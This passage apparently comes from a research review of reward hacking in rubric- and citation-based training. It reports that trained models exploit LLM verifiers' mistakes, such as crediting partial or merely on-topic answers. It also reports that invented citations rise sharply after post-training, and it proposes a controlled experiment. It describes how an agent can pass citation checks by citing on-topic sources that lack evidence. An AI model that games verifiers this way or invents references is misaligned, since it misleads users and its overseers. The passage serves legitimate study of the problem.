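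Before training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about 10% of all the medical criteria and 20% of the scientific ones, judged by the majority of the three. During training, the share of newly credited criteria that were wrong rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The before and during figures have different denominators, but they show why a test on ordinary answers can understate the problem. Training reinforces answers that raise the score, and many of the easiest ways to raise it exploit the verifier's mistakes. With GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier, the share of newly credited criteria that were wrong stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

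Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe the cause of each of 53,447 wrong credits and grouped the descriptions. In 32.9% of cases, the verifier had accepted an answer that met only one part of a multi-part criterion. In 21.1%, it had checked only whether the answer was on the right topic. These proportions hardly changed during training, so topical mention became more common at about the same rate as the other errors. The verifier was checking the agent's own answer, not a cited source, so the 21.1% can't serve as an estimate for citations.

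Even with a more accurate verifier, training made answers worse in some ways. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B, the three judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the criteria, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without the criteria. The trained model's answers were more complete but also longer and less accurate. About 90% of the weight in the criteria rewarded answers for including something. A citation reward could fail in the same way if the agent filled its reports with easily sourced facts that don't answer the question.

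### Invented references

In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, a preregistered study of references to works that don't exist, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 legal, scientific and medical questions to twelve open models. Some were base models, which had only learned to predict text, and others had gone through post-training, the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and suit people's preferences. The overall rate of invented citations was 4.8% before post-training and 56.7% after.

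Naboulsi also changed the prompt while keeping each model the same. Asking for citations raised the rate by 47.8 percentage points more in post-trained models than in base models. Asking for an equally long answer had a much smaller effect, so length alone doesn't explain the increase. In a further test, a simple model that was given only surface features of the citations, and not whether the works existed, chose the post-trained models' answers 86% of the time. It mainly favoured answers with more citations.

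These results fit the idea that training rewarded answers for looking well sourced. But invented citations did not increase most on the questions where Naboulsi had predicted they would. A model may also invent references because the prompt asks for some. Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is possible but unproven, since the study never varied the reward during training.

DR Tulu checks that cited snippets were actually retrieved, which removes most of the benefit of inventing a source, because an invented source isn't in the agent's search results. The agent can still pass this check by citing a source that is on topic but contains no evidence for the claim.

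### The missing experiment

None of these training runs isolates whether a lenient verifier teaches an agent to cite on-topic sources that don't support its claims. Arunkumar and colleagues came closest, because they changed only the verifier and could measure the damage exactly. But their agents cited features of a request rather than documents, and mostly added useless citations alongside good ones instead of replacing the good ones.

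A direct test would train two copies of one search agent with verifiers that differ only in how often they accept on-topic sources that contain no evidence for the claim. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a testbed that adds chosen biases to an LLM judge during training, and a bias towards matching topics could be one of them. People would have to read a sample of the final citations, because another LLM judge might share the bias and count the learned errors as improvements. The test should also include questions with no supporting source among the searchable documents, because the simple model above predicts the most harm there.
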